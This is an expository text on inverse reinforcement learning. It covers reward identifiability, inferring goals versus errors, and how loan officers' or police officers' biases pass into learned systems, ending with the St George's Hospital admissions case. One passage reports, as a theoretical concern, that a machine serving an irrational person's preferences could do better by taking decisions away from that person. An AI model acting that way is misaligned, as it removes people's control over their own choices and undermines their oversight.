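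A noise level that differs between groups can look like a preference. Suppose an officer wants the same things from every applicant but reads immigrants' files less carefully, so that α is 1 for other applicants and 0.5 for immigrants. An application with a score of 1.1 is then approved 75% of the time for others and 63% for immigrants, and a model with a single noise level attributes the gap to a weight of −0.55 on "immigrant". For weak applications with a score of −1.1, the approval rates are 25% and 37%, and the weight is +0.55. A bank should fit a separate noise level for each group and check whether the weight on "immigrant" remains. Strong immigrant applicants are approved less often in both cases, but an officer who reads their files carelessly needs a different remedy from one who doesn't want to lend to them.

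## Separating an expert's goals from the expert's errors

A loan officer who reads files carelessly and one who doesn't want to lend can leave similar records, so a bank that wants to correct its officers' errors has to separate those errors from the officers' aims. Even when an expert makes no mistakes, many rewards lead to the same best behaviour, though watching the expert in more situations can largely settle which reward the expert has. More watching isn't enough when the expert makes mistakes, because someone pursuing a good aim badly can make the same decisions as someone competently pursuing a bad one.

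### Many rewards with the same best policy

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, but informative rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose a driver can reach the office in one step by a back road, or in two steps by driving to a bridge and then crossing it. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | Set off for the bridge | Cross the bridge to the office | Take the back road |
|---|---|---|---|
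| Reward A | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Reward B | 9 | 0 | 8 |

The bridge route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under reward A and 9 + 0 = 9 under reward B, so the driver takes the bridge in both cases. Under A the driver likes arriving by the bridge, and under B the driver likes setting out for it.

Reward B is reward A plus a potential-based shaping term, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* as a safe way to add bonuses to a reward. It has the same form as the *h* terms in AIRL, γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where the number Φ(*s*) is the state's potential. Here the bridge has a potential of 10 and every other place has 0, so the move to the bridge gains 9 and the move off it loses 10. As in AIRL, the additions cancel over a whole run, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling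 the reward, can alter the best policy in some environment. They traced some well-known failures to bonuses that lacked this form. In one, a simulated cyclist who earned a bonus for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect it again on every lap.

Rewards A and B lead to different predictions once the roads change. If a diversion sends the bridge road into a dead end, a planner using reward A takes the back road, which is worth 8. A planner using reward B, which gives 9 points for taking the bridge road, drives into the dead end.

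### What a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for an expert who follows the causal maximum entropy model with a known noise level λ. Pick any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the observed policy and has those numbers as its values:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

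The record determines the first term but does not constrain *v*. With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy provides only 300 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one, which leaves the other 100 undetermined.

Suppose the learner also observes someone who has the same reward but a different discount factor, or who acts in an environment where actions have different effects. This gives a second expression for the same *f*. Setting the two expressions equal yields 400 equations in 200 unknowns, one value per state in each situation. Cao and colleagues show that if the situations differ enough, the solution determines the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. In the bridge example, observing a less patient driver, with a discount factor of 0.5, would distinguish reward A from reward B. Under reward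 A the bridge route is worth only 5 to this driver, who takes the back road, while under reward B it is still worth 9.

But if the two situations are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the estimated reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments can guarantee a reward that predicts behaviour in new ones, even if the true reward remains partly unknown.

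This ambiguity mostly disappears for single loan decisions. With γ = 0, the formula reduces to λ ln π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*). Because *v*(*s*) adds the same amount to the scores for approving and refusing an application, setting the refusal score to zero eliminates it. But the calculation requires knowing the rule that connects the officer's aims to their decisions, and a bank doesn't know that rule.

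### Many pairs of goals and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call that rule a planner. A planner *p* takes a reward *R* and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. The learner sees only the policy π and has to find a planner and a reward such that *p*(*R*) = π.

Consider the officer who gives too much weight to last month's bank balance. At least four pairs produce this officer's decisions:

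| What the officer wants | How the officer plans | What a system that served those aims would do |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid loans | Overrates last month's balance | Approve applicants who are likely to repay |
| To make exactly the decisions in the record | Perfectly rationally | Repeat every decision |
| To avoid exactly those decisions | Perfectly perversely, always choosing the worst option | Reverse every decision |
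| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever the aims | Anything, since every decision scores zero |

The rational pair uses a reward of 1 for the action the officer takes and 0 for any other, with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The perverse pair negates the reward and uses a planner that picks the lowest. Any sensible pair can be negated in the same way. Negating the pair in the first row describes an officer who wants loans to default and is exactly as bad at causing defaults as the real officer is good at avoiding them.

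All these pairs predict the same decisions, so observing more of the officer's decisions can't separate them. Changing the environment doesn't help either, because a planner can be perverse in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains even when the learner knows the policy perfectly in every situation. They also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever a machine then does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

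This matters to a bank that wants to keep the officer's aims and remove the officer's errors, because each row of the table separates the two differently. A bank that only wants to repeat the officer's decisions does not need to make this distinction.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual response to too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

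1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The rational, perverse and habitual pairs each need only a few extra lines on top of a program for the policy, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does". They are about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Turning a sensible pair into its negative takes two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

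A few aims and a few biases may be the most compact account of thousands of decisions, but the rational pair can use the same account. Its reward can contain a program that computes what the officer would do, given those aims and biases, and defines doing that as the officer's goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the others, because it has to specify the size of every bias and people disagree about what counts as a bias. The third step doesn't need this conjecture. If simplicity can't distinguish wanting repayment from wanting default, a bank can't rely on it. The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code, but only by already knowing that answer.

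The learner therefore needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. People must share some of these, because they judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Noisy rationality is a strong assumption of this kind. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses a weaker one. It sets an upper limit on how far each expert falls short of the best policy, without specifying how the expert goes wrong. A tight limit excludes the perverse explanation, because a perverse expert falls as far short as possible, but a limit that is too low also excludes the true reward.

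Evidence from outside the record of decisions can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confident manner that his hand is better. Both calculations lead to the same action, but someone who could inspect Alice's calculation could tell which goal she had. If Alice is human, that would first require knowing what her brain activity represents. Asking her is easier, but it means assuming that she is honest and knows what she wants, and even the order of questions can change what people say they value.

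### Building known errors into the model

The most direct approach is to model people's errors explicitly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. With *k* = 1, the person prefers $100 today, valued at 100, to $110 tomorrow, valued at 55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, valued at 3.44, to $100 in 30 days, valued at 3.23, so they plan to wait for the $110 and then change their mind on day 30.

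In their example, someone takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. Ordinary IRL would treat this as a taste for donuts or as noise. Their model can also infer that the person prefers the café but failed to foresee the temptation. If someone else takes a longer route that avoids the shop, the model can infer that this person foresaw the temptation. The model calculates a joint probability for the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise.

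In one test the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% chose the café. This is weak support for the model, because the margin of error was seven points and the participants had no way to know the right answer either. Allowing for more errors also adds possible explanations for the same behavior. For example, if a noodle shop on the longer route is closed, the person may have taken that route believing the shop was open.

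Later work covers other failings. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with imperfect memories, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's policy stays fixed during observation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models limited attention. The standard IRL model it fits for comparison can add a bonus for driving over ice, because a driver who overlooks ice can resemble one who enjoys driving over it. Some decisions only look like errors because the record omits something the expert knew, as Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

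The best recent evidence from real people concerns limited foresight. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) extends AIRL with several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in each situation. On maps and traffic scenarios it hadn't seen, the model predicted 64.7% of the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 71.8% of the actions of 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for standard AIRL.

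These substantial gains in prediction can't establish that the inferred reward is right, because a perverse pair of planner and reward could predict just as well. Kim and colleagues found that their reward was consistent with standard AIRL's, so the improvement probably came from the better planner. Measures based on the inferred foresight also correlated with how anxious and impulsive people said they were, which is independent evidence about how they plan but not about what they want.

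### Learning the errors from data

No list of known errors will be complete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the expert's planner along with the reward. Their experts were simulated agents in 14-by-14 gridworlds, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One expert was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically, and one looked only a few steps ahead. Another overestimated the chance that its moves would succeed, and the last underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

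A neural network took the part of the planner. It received a map and a reward and returned a policy, and the researchers could adjust either the network or the reward until the policy matched the expert's. Since Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that this can't work without further assumptions, Shah and colleagues tried two:

- **Some goals are known.** The learner saw 7,000 tasks with their rewards and trained the planner on them. It then kept the planner fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
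- **The expert is close to optimal.** The learner saw 8,000 tasks without rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the expert.

Both versions also assume that the expert makes the same kind of error in every task. The researchers scored each inferred reward by finding the optimal behaviour for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum possible true reward that behaviour collected. The table shows the average scores for the six noise-free experts, the six noisy experts and all twelve together.

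| Method | Noise-free experts | Noisy experts | All experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal expert | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known goals | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near optimal, then learns | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network that learns without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
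| Exact planner instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

The score of 2.6% is to be expected, given Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. With no assumption that the expert was competent, the learner found rewards that fitted the expert's behaviour but were almost worthless as goals.

With either assumption, learning the planner did better on average than fixing it in advance. Shah and colleagues were still lukewarm, because the network was a poor planner. For the optimal expert, an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned networks only 87% to 89%, so they concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. That holds for the noise-free experts, including the biased ones. They suggest this is because a biased expert who still ends up at the best square reveals where it is. For noisy experts, the learned networks did better, and the exact planner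 scored barely half as much as the network trained on known goals.

These were small simulations with unusually large amounts of data and no human experts. Still, a bank could use the idea of known goals. It could give an officer practice files with the instruction to consider only repayment, then measure the officer's errors and use them to interpret the real decisions. This would work only if the officer made the same errors on the practice files as on real ones.

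### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

Any model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much a small mistake in the model affects what the learner infers. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the noisy-rationality model is fairly robust to such mistakes. A learner that assumes the exponential formula still infers a reward with the right optimal policies when the expert's noise follows some other formula, provided the expert takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal expert has no such guarantee when that assumption is wrong. The guarantee also doesn't cover systematic errors, because an expert like the officer who overrates bank balances will usually make the wrong decision on some kinds of application.

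Inverse reinforcement learning is more sensitive to mistaken beliefs about the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same two researchers, measures the distance between rewards by how differently they rank policies. It proves that the standard models can't guarantee a reasonably accurate reward if the learner has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, though a mistake about the noise level does no harm.

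In the bridge example, a tiny mistake about the discount factor can change which route is chosen. Raising the bridge's potential from 10 to 1,000 makes setting off for the bridge score 900 and crossing it score −990. At a discount factor of 0.9, the route is still worth 900 − 891 = 9 and still beats the back road. At 0.91 it is worth −0.9, and the back road wins. With a larger potential, an even smaller mistake would reverse the choice.

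Hardly anyone has a reward like that. The theorem describes the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid it, if the true reward is still among them. Their result about discounting also requires actions to affect the next state, which loan decisions don't do in the one-step model.

A lender is more likely to be wrong about what the officer believes. Suppose an officer values a repaid loan at 1 and a default at −4, and 90% of applicants with low balances would repay. Lending to them is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, so a noisily rational officer who knew this would approve 62% of them. But this officer believes that only 70% would repay, which lowers the expected value to −0.5 and the approval rate to 38%. A learner that assumes the officer knows the true rate can explain this only by adding a penalty of 1 for low balances. The learned reward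 then treats the officer's false belief as a preference, and a system trained on it would keep refusing these applicants even with perfect forecasts of repayment.

Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed policy can lead to a very wrong reward. But their measure of error doesn't account for the strength of a preference. Two experts with weak but opposite preferences can make almost identical choices, and the measure still counts their preferences as completely different. If the expert barely cares, the mistake may do little harm.

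*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective. If an expert acts in every environment as a noisily rational person with a reward close to the true one would, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual estimation error. The proof needs some randomness in the expert's choices. The benchmark is also the expert's own performance, so a learner could meet it and still overrate bank balances.

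### Machines that stay uncertain

The methods described so far produce a reward, or a distribution over rewards, that a system then pursues. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed keeping the person involved. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward and treats everything the person does as evidence about the reward. The person also has a reason to teach. An officer who knows the system is learning might let it watch decisions on borderline applications, because easy ones reveal little.

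When a system is uncertain about an expert's goals, it can be worth asking the expert. Suppose a lending system assigns equal probability to a certain loan being worth 1 or −1 by the officer's aims, while a refusal is worth 0. Approving and refusing then both have an expected value of 0. If the system refers the application to the officer and follows the answer, the decision is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability. Referring reduces the value by 0.2, so the expected value is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The system can also learn something from the answer about the next application.

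That calculation assumes that the officer never errs. If the officer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking and following the answer is worth 0.3 − *e*, so a system that knew *e* to be above 0.3 would do better not to ask than to ask and follow the answer. If *e* were 0.9, it would do best to ask and do the opposite. An assistance game therefore still needs a model of how a person's acts relate to their aims. A machine that gave equal probability to a sensible pair and its negative would never learn which was right, because both predict every act equally well.

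A good model of the person's errors creates a different problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine built to satisfy an irrational person's preferences can do so better by taking decisions away from that person. In their formal model, the reward doesn't count people's control over their own choices unless someone adds it.

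## How an expert's bias reaches the learned system

Suppose a loan officer judges each applicant's creditworthiness and then takes 0.8 off the score of anyone from group B, although applicants with the same creditworthiness repay equally often in both groups. The officer is inconsistent, so the score sets the odds of approval and not the decision itself:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{refuse})} = \text{creditworthiness} - 0.8 \times (1 \text{ if group B, otherwise } 0)$$

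At a creditworthiness of 1, an applicant from group A has a 73% chance of approval and an applicant from group B has a 55% chance. With enough records, a clone reproduces these rates. IRL reproduces them too, but if group membership is one of the features, the bias is also visible as a weight of −0.8 on membership in group B.

### Deleting the group

Deleting group membership from the records before training can leave some of the bias in place, because other features may correlate with group. Suppose the groups are the same size and the town has two postcodes, with 80% of group B living in the south and 80% of group A in the north. At a creditworthiness of 1, the officer approved 70% of northern applicants and 59% of southern ones, only because most southerners belong to group B. A model without the group feature reproduces this difference by giving the southern postcode a weight of about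 −0.48, which is −0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2). At the same creditworthiness, it then approves 67% of group A and 61% of group B.

The gap has shrunk from 18 percentage points to 6.5, or 36% of its original size. Because the postcode is an imperfect guide to group membership, the gap shrinks in two stages. When the model learns, the weight falls to 60% of what it was. When the model decides, a fifth of group B avoid the penalty because they live in the north, and a fifth of group A receive it because they live in the south. This leaves 60% of the 60%, or 36%. If the postcode matched the group 90% of the time, 64% of the gap would remain, and at 95% it would be 81%. A real application also contains a name, a school and an employer, which together may identify the group much better than any one of them does.

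Features that belong in a lending decision can also absorb the bias. If applicants from group B tend to have shorter credit histories, the weight on credit history length absorbs part of the missing −0.8. The learned reward then seems to describe a cautious lender, and none of its weights looks suspicious.

The same thing can happen in robotics, where designers rarely use attributes such as gender as inputs. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* that a robot trained on recordings of how people walk around one another may infer gender from the paths alone, even if a person looking at those paths could not.

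So far the learned systems have approved applicants with the same probabilities as the officer. A bank would probably prefer a consistent system that always makes the more likely decision, which changes the results for borderline applicants. The table compares approval rates at two levels of creditworthiness.

| Who decides | Group A, at 1 | Group B, at 1 | Group A, at 0.5 | Group B, at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
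| The officer, or a system with the officer's odds | 73% | 55% | 62% | 43% |
| System with group, always taking the likelier decision | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| System with postcode only, using the learned odds | 67% | 61% | 56% | 49% |
| System with postcode only, always taking the likelier decision | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

At a creditworthiness of 1, consistency removes the gap. At 0.5, it widens the officer's gap from 20 points to 100, or to 60 if the bank removed group membership from the data. The officer's decisions varied, so an applicant from group B might be approved on one day and rejected on another, whereas the consistent system makes the same decision every time. Whether automation helps or hurts group B overall therefore depends on how many applicants are near the borderline.

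### Matching an expert who is unfair

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns the apprentice's performance under the expert's own reward, which here includes the deduction. The officer's reward for approving someone from group B with a creditworthiness of 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and the reward for refusing is 0. A system that ignored group membership and approved this applicant would score 0.3 lower than one that refused, so by the theorem's standard it would be the worse apprentice.

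The theorem applies to this officer as it did to the "nasty" driver, whose apprentice learned to hit other cars. If a bank shows that its system performs as well as its officers under the officers' reward function, it has shown that the copying worked, but it needs a standard from outside the officers' decisions to show that the system is fair.

### When the system learns from outcomes

Repayment looks like such a standard, but the bank sees it only on the loans its officer approved, a problem called selective labels. Similarly, a college sees the grades only of students it admitted, and the police find out whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) found mathematically that whether a biased choice of whom to approve or search produces a biased system depends on what the system learns to predict, although it is commonly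 believed that it always does.

Their main example is a police officer deciding whom to search. The officer sees recorded facts *X*, such as a person's age and the location, and unrecorded facts *U*, such as how the person is behaving. *R* is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people, and *Y* is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. Finding contraband is worth 1 to the officer and every search costs *c*. A biased officer also gains an extra τ from searching an African American, and therefore searches whenever

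$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, U, R] \;\ge\; c - \tau R$$

With *c* = 0.3 and τ = 0.1, the officer searches white pedestrians who seem at least 30% likely to be carrying something and African Americans who seem at least 20% likely. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, but the extra payoff τ can also represent a misperception, as long as the officer acts as if the threshold were lower for one group.

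Rambachan and Roth then examine how increasing τ affects African Americans with a given set of recorded facts. They prove three theorems, one for each thing a system might predict.

When a system learns to predict whether an officer will search someone, the predicted probability of a search never falls as τ rises, and usually it rises. A higher τ lowers the officer's bar for searching, which adds people to those searched and removes nobody, so the system inherits the officer's bias. This theorem covers both cloning and IRL for one-step decisions, because both fit the officer's decisions.

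**Predicting contraband among the people searched.** Here the prediction never rises as τ grows, and usually it falls, so the system becomes more lenient towards African Americans as the officer becomes more biased. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. Let μ be the average risk among people with the same race and recorded facts, and let *U*\* be the amount by which the unrecorded facts raise or lower one person's risk. The average among those searched is

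$$\mu + \mathbb{E}\big[\,U^* \,\big|\, U^* \ge (c - \tau R) - \mu\,\big]$$

The officer picks out people who behave suspiciously, so the second term is positive and the system overestimates the risk of everyone else. Raising τ brings less suspicious people into the sample, which lowers the average. If the officer searched every African American, he would not be selecting them by behaviour, so the system's estimate for African Americans would be correct, though its estimate for white people would still be too high.

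If the system predicts contraband and counts everyone the officer did not search as carrying none, it inherits the bias again. The prediction never falls as τ grows, because more searches can only increase the number of people found with contraband. Rambachan and Roth note that filling in missing outcomes this way is common in some medical applications. For example, a hospital might count patients it never tested for a disease as healthy.

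In lending, bias sets a higher standard for approving the group it harms and so produces fewer records of that group, but the same results hold. Suppose a bank has many applicants with identical files. After interviewing them, the loan officer can tell that a third have a 90% chance of repaying, a third have a 70% chance and a third have a 50% chance, but doesn't record this in the files. The officer lends to members of group A whose chance is at least 60% and requires at least 80% from group B.

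| What the system predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the officer | 67% | 33% |
| Repayment, among approved applicants | 80% | 90% |
| Repayment, with refusals counted as defaults | 53% | 30% |
| True repayment rate if everyone got a loan | 70% | 70% |

All three predictions come from the same files and the same officer. The model trained on approved loans favours group B, because this officer approved only excellent borrowers from that group. It also underestimates the default rate, by 20 percentage points for group B and 10 for group A. A bank that relied on its prediction would lend to every group B applicant with this file, expecting 10% to default, but 30% would. Those defaults would be bad for the bank and might also be bad for the borrowers.

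Reversal means that the system treats group B better than it would have if the officer had been less biased. The system could still refuse group B's members more often than group A's if past disadvantage had left group B with much lower repayment rates. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting decisions are fair. They argue that if a system trained on a biased officer's records is too harsh on a group, then one trained on an unbiased officer's records would be at least as harsh.

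### Simulated police searches

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorems with records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a New York City programme under which police stopped people in the street. The data for 2008 to 2013 cover over 4 million stops and more than 350,000 searches. They kept only stops of African Americans and non-Hispanic white people and proceeded as follows:

1. Take the stops that led to a search, so that the result is known, and split them at random into two parts.
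2. In one part, use logistic regression to predict contraband from race, age, gender, build, time, place and the officer's stated reason for the stop.
3. In the other part, treat a person as never searched if the predicted risk is below a threshold, and use a different threshold for each race. The gap between the thresholds is the simulated bias.
4. Hide the stated reason, which now plays the part of the unrecorded facts, and train new systems on what remains.

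Half of the people in the second part always counted as searched, and African Americans made up 80% to 95% of the people searched, depending on the simulated level of bias. For each level, Rambachan and Roth measured what share of African Americans each system placed in the riskier half of the population. As the bias grew, this share fell for the system that predicted contraband among people searched. It rose for the systems that predicted the search itself or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing.

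This shows that the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect estimation, also work with an ordinary regression on a real dataset. It does not show that real police records lead to reversal, because the researchers created the bias themselves, in the form the theory requires, and chose which facts to hide.

### What reversal depends on

Several conditions have to hold, and in lending some of them are doubtful.

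The bias makes group B look like better borrowers than they are only if the officer knows something predictive that the file omits. If the officer in the table had skipped the interviews, every applicant with that file would have looked 70% likely to repay, so the officer would have approved all of them from group A and none from group B, leaving no loans from which to predict group B's repayment. A less biased officer who also skipped the interviews, with a bar of 65% for group B, would have approved everyone, and 70% of borrowers in each group would have repaid.

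The outcome must also be measured without bias. The police example would fail this condition if officers planted evidence on African Americans or ignored evidence against white people. A lender can distort its records more subtly, for example by giving struggling borrowers from group A a few extra weeks to pay but not those from group B. If this leads it to record 15% of group B's eventual repayers as defaulters, the recorded repayment rate among approved applicants from group B drops from 90% to 76.5%, below group A's 80%, and the reversal disappears.

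Rambachan and Roth also assume that the officer judges everyone's risk correctly but applies a different threshold to each group. Their results still hold if the officer makes random errors in judging risk, under a technical condition on how the errors are distributed. But they may not hold if the officer relies on stereotypes or judges one group less accurately than the other, like the officer who reads immigrants' files carelessly.

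The theorem about reversal also assumes that the system can use race. If race is removed from the data, the result is the same when the other features identify race perfectly. Otherwise, the reversal may or may not occur. Suppose nearly all of group A live in the north and nearly all of group B in the south, and the officer's extra refusals fall on the few members of group B in the north. The northerners who still get loans have then been selected more strictly, so the system raises its estimate for the north, which mostly benefits group A. Removing race can therefore prevent a reversal that would have helped the people the officer mistreated.

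If the officer had tried to help group B by lowering the bar and approving all three kinds of applicant, 70% of its approved loans would have been repaid, against 80% for group A. A system trained on those loans would be harsher on group B because of the officer's leniency.

### Why inconsistent experts are easier to correct

If a loan officer never lends to a certain kind of applicant, there is no record of how such applicants would have done. Occasional exceptions, made in a good mood or by mistake, provide some of that evidence, as a small experiment would. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) works out how much of this accidental experimentation a system needs.

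In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two types of candidate for a job test. One type passes more often, but the recruiter is biased in favour of the other. The recruiter's mood, the weather and other irrelevant influences sometimes outweigh the bias, so that the recruiter picks the better type with some probability *q*, which is at most one half. Engineers then train a system to predict whether a candidate will be tested and pass, counting untested candidates as failures. If the favoured type passes with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> and the better type with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, the system's estimates are (1 − *q*)*p*<sub>0</sub> and *qp*<sub>1</sub>. It always picks the type with the higher estimate, so it corrects the bias only if

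$$q > \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1}$$

| Pass rate, favoured and better type | How often the recruiter picks the better type | System's estimate, favoured and better type | Pass rate of those chosen, recruiter and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 30% | 28% and 18% | 46% and 40% |
| 40% and 60% | 45% | 22% and 27% | 49% and 60% |
| 20% and 80% | 30% | 14% and 24% | 38% and 80% |

In the top row, the recruiter is too consistent for the system to discover which type is better. It infers that the favoured type is better, always picks it, and does worse than the recruiter, who chose the better type 30% of the time. The same effect left borderline applicants from group B with no chance of a loan. In the bottom row, the recruiter is equally consistent, but the difference between the types is large enough for the system to find. A little inconsistency is enough to expose the most harmful biases,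 but smaller ones need more.

Even when the system picks the right type, it underestimates that type's advantage. In the middle row, it estimates rates of 22% and 27% for the two types, when the true rates are 40% and 60%. Cowgill proves that this distortion disappears only if the recruiter chooses at random, which no employer would want.

Cowgill's result is compatible with Rambachan and Roth's proof that a system inherits bias when it counts unselected people as negatives. They compare systems trained on more and less biased experts, while Cowgill compares a system with the expert it learned from. A system can become worse as its expert becomes more biased and still be better than that expert. Much of the difficulty in Cowgill's model also comes from how the engineers label untested candidates. If the engineers trained only on candidates who took the test, the pass rates would be 40% and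 60%, and with enough data any amount of noise would reveal this difference.

That shortcut works because the noise in his model is unrelated to a candidate's quality, and the recruiter knows nothing relevant that the records omit. An officer who approves an unusual applicant after a good interview is using information the records omit, so the repayment rate of such applicants would overstate how well similar applicants who were rejected would do. Random differences between officers work as well as one officer's moods, so a bank that assigns files to officers at random may already have the variation it needs.

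Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than other people but also more biased towards their own specialities. If so, a system would learn less about the decision-maker's mistakes from an expert's records than from other people's. The usual check on a model, how well it fits the data, also favours consistent records, because a system fits a consistent expert's record closely and an inconsistent expert's record badly. An engineer who looks for a good fit will therefore tend to choose the records that preserve bias.

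None of this helps a clone, which treats a lucky approval like any other. The approval slightly raises the clone's estimated approval rate for that kind of applicant, whether or not the applicant repays. Only a system that also learns whether the applicant repaid can learn from the accident.

Cowgill also warns against reading a system's weights as a measure of its effect on people. Measuring that effect requires comparing the system's decisions with those people would have made otherwise. In the loan example, the system given the postcode assigns a weight of −0.48 to the area where most of group B live. If it uses the learned odds, it approves 61% of group B at a creditworthiness of 1, compared with the officer's 55%. If it always takes the likelier decision, the same weight reduces approvals for group B at a creditworthiness of 0.5 from 43% to 20%.

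### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-documented case of a system inheriting its experts' bias began in the 1970s, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, found the first screening of applications slow and inconsistent. The school rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage without an interview and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed, so the first screening largely decided who became a student. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened applicants and wrote a program by hand to mimic them.

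In *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report that by 1979 he had adjusted the program so that its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. That year the school ran the program alongside its human assessors. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from an applicant's surname and place of birth. A non-European name could count against an applicant by 15 points, and being a woman counted against her by three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson estimate that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. They stress that the program introduced no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

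Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, discovered the penalties in 1986, when he happened to pass an administrator using the program. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-white woman, with everything else unchanged. The score rose from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. No one could have run this test on the human selectors, because they would almost certainly have remembered the application when they saw it again.

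Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found it guilty of discrimination. In a 1988 parliamentary answer (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*), the government said the school accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its procedures. The school later offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

The school's validation could not have caught the problem, because it tested whether the program agreed with the panel, and the panel discriminated. If discrimination changed the result for 60 of 2,000 applicants, an otherwise identical program without the penalties would have disagreed with the panel on about another 3% of applications, and the school would have rated this fairer program as less accurate.

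The makeup of the student body didn't reveal the program's bias either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) explains that many non-white applicants whom the program had marked down got good exam results and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. Clearing accounted for 37% of the school's non-white entrants and 11% of its white ones.

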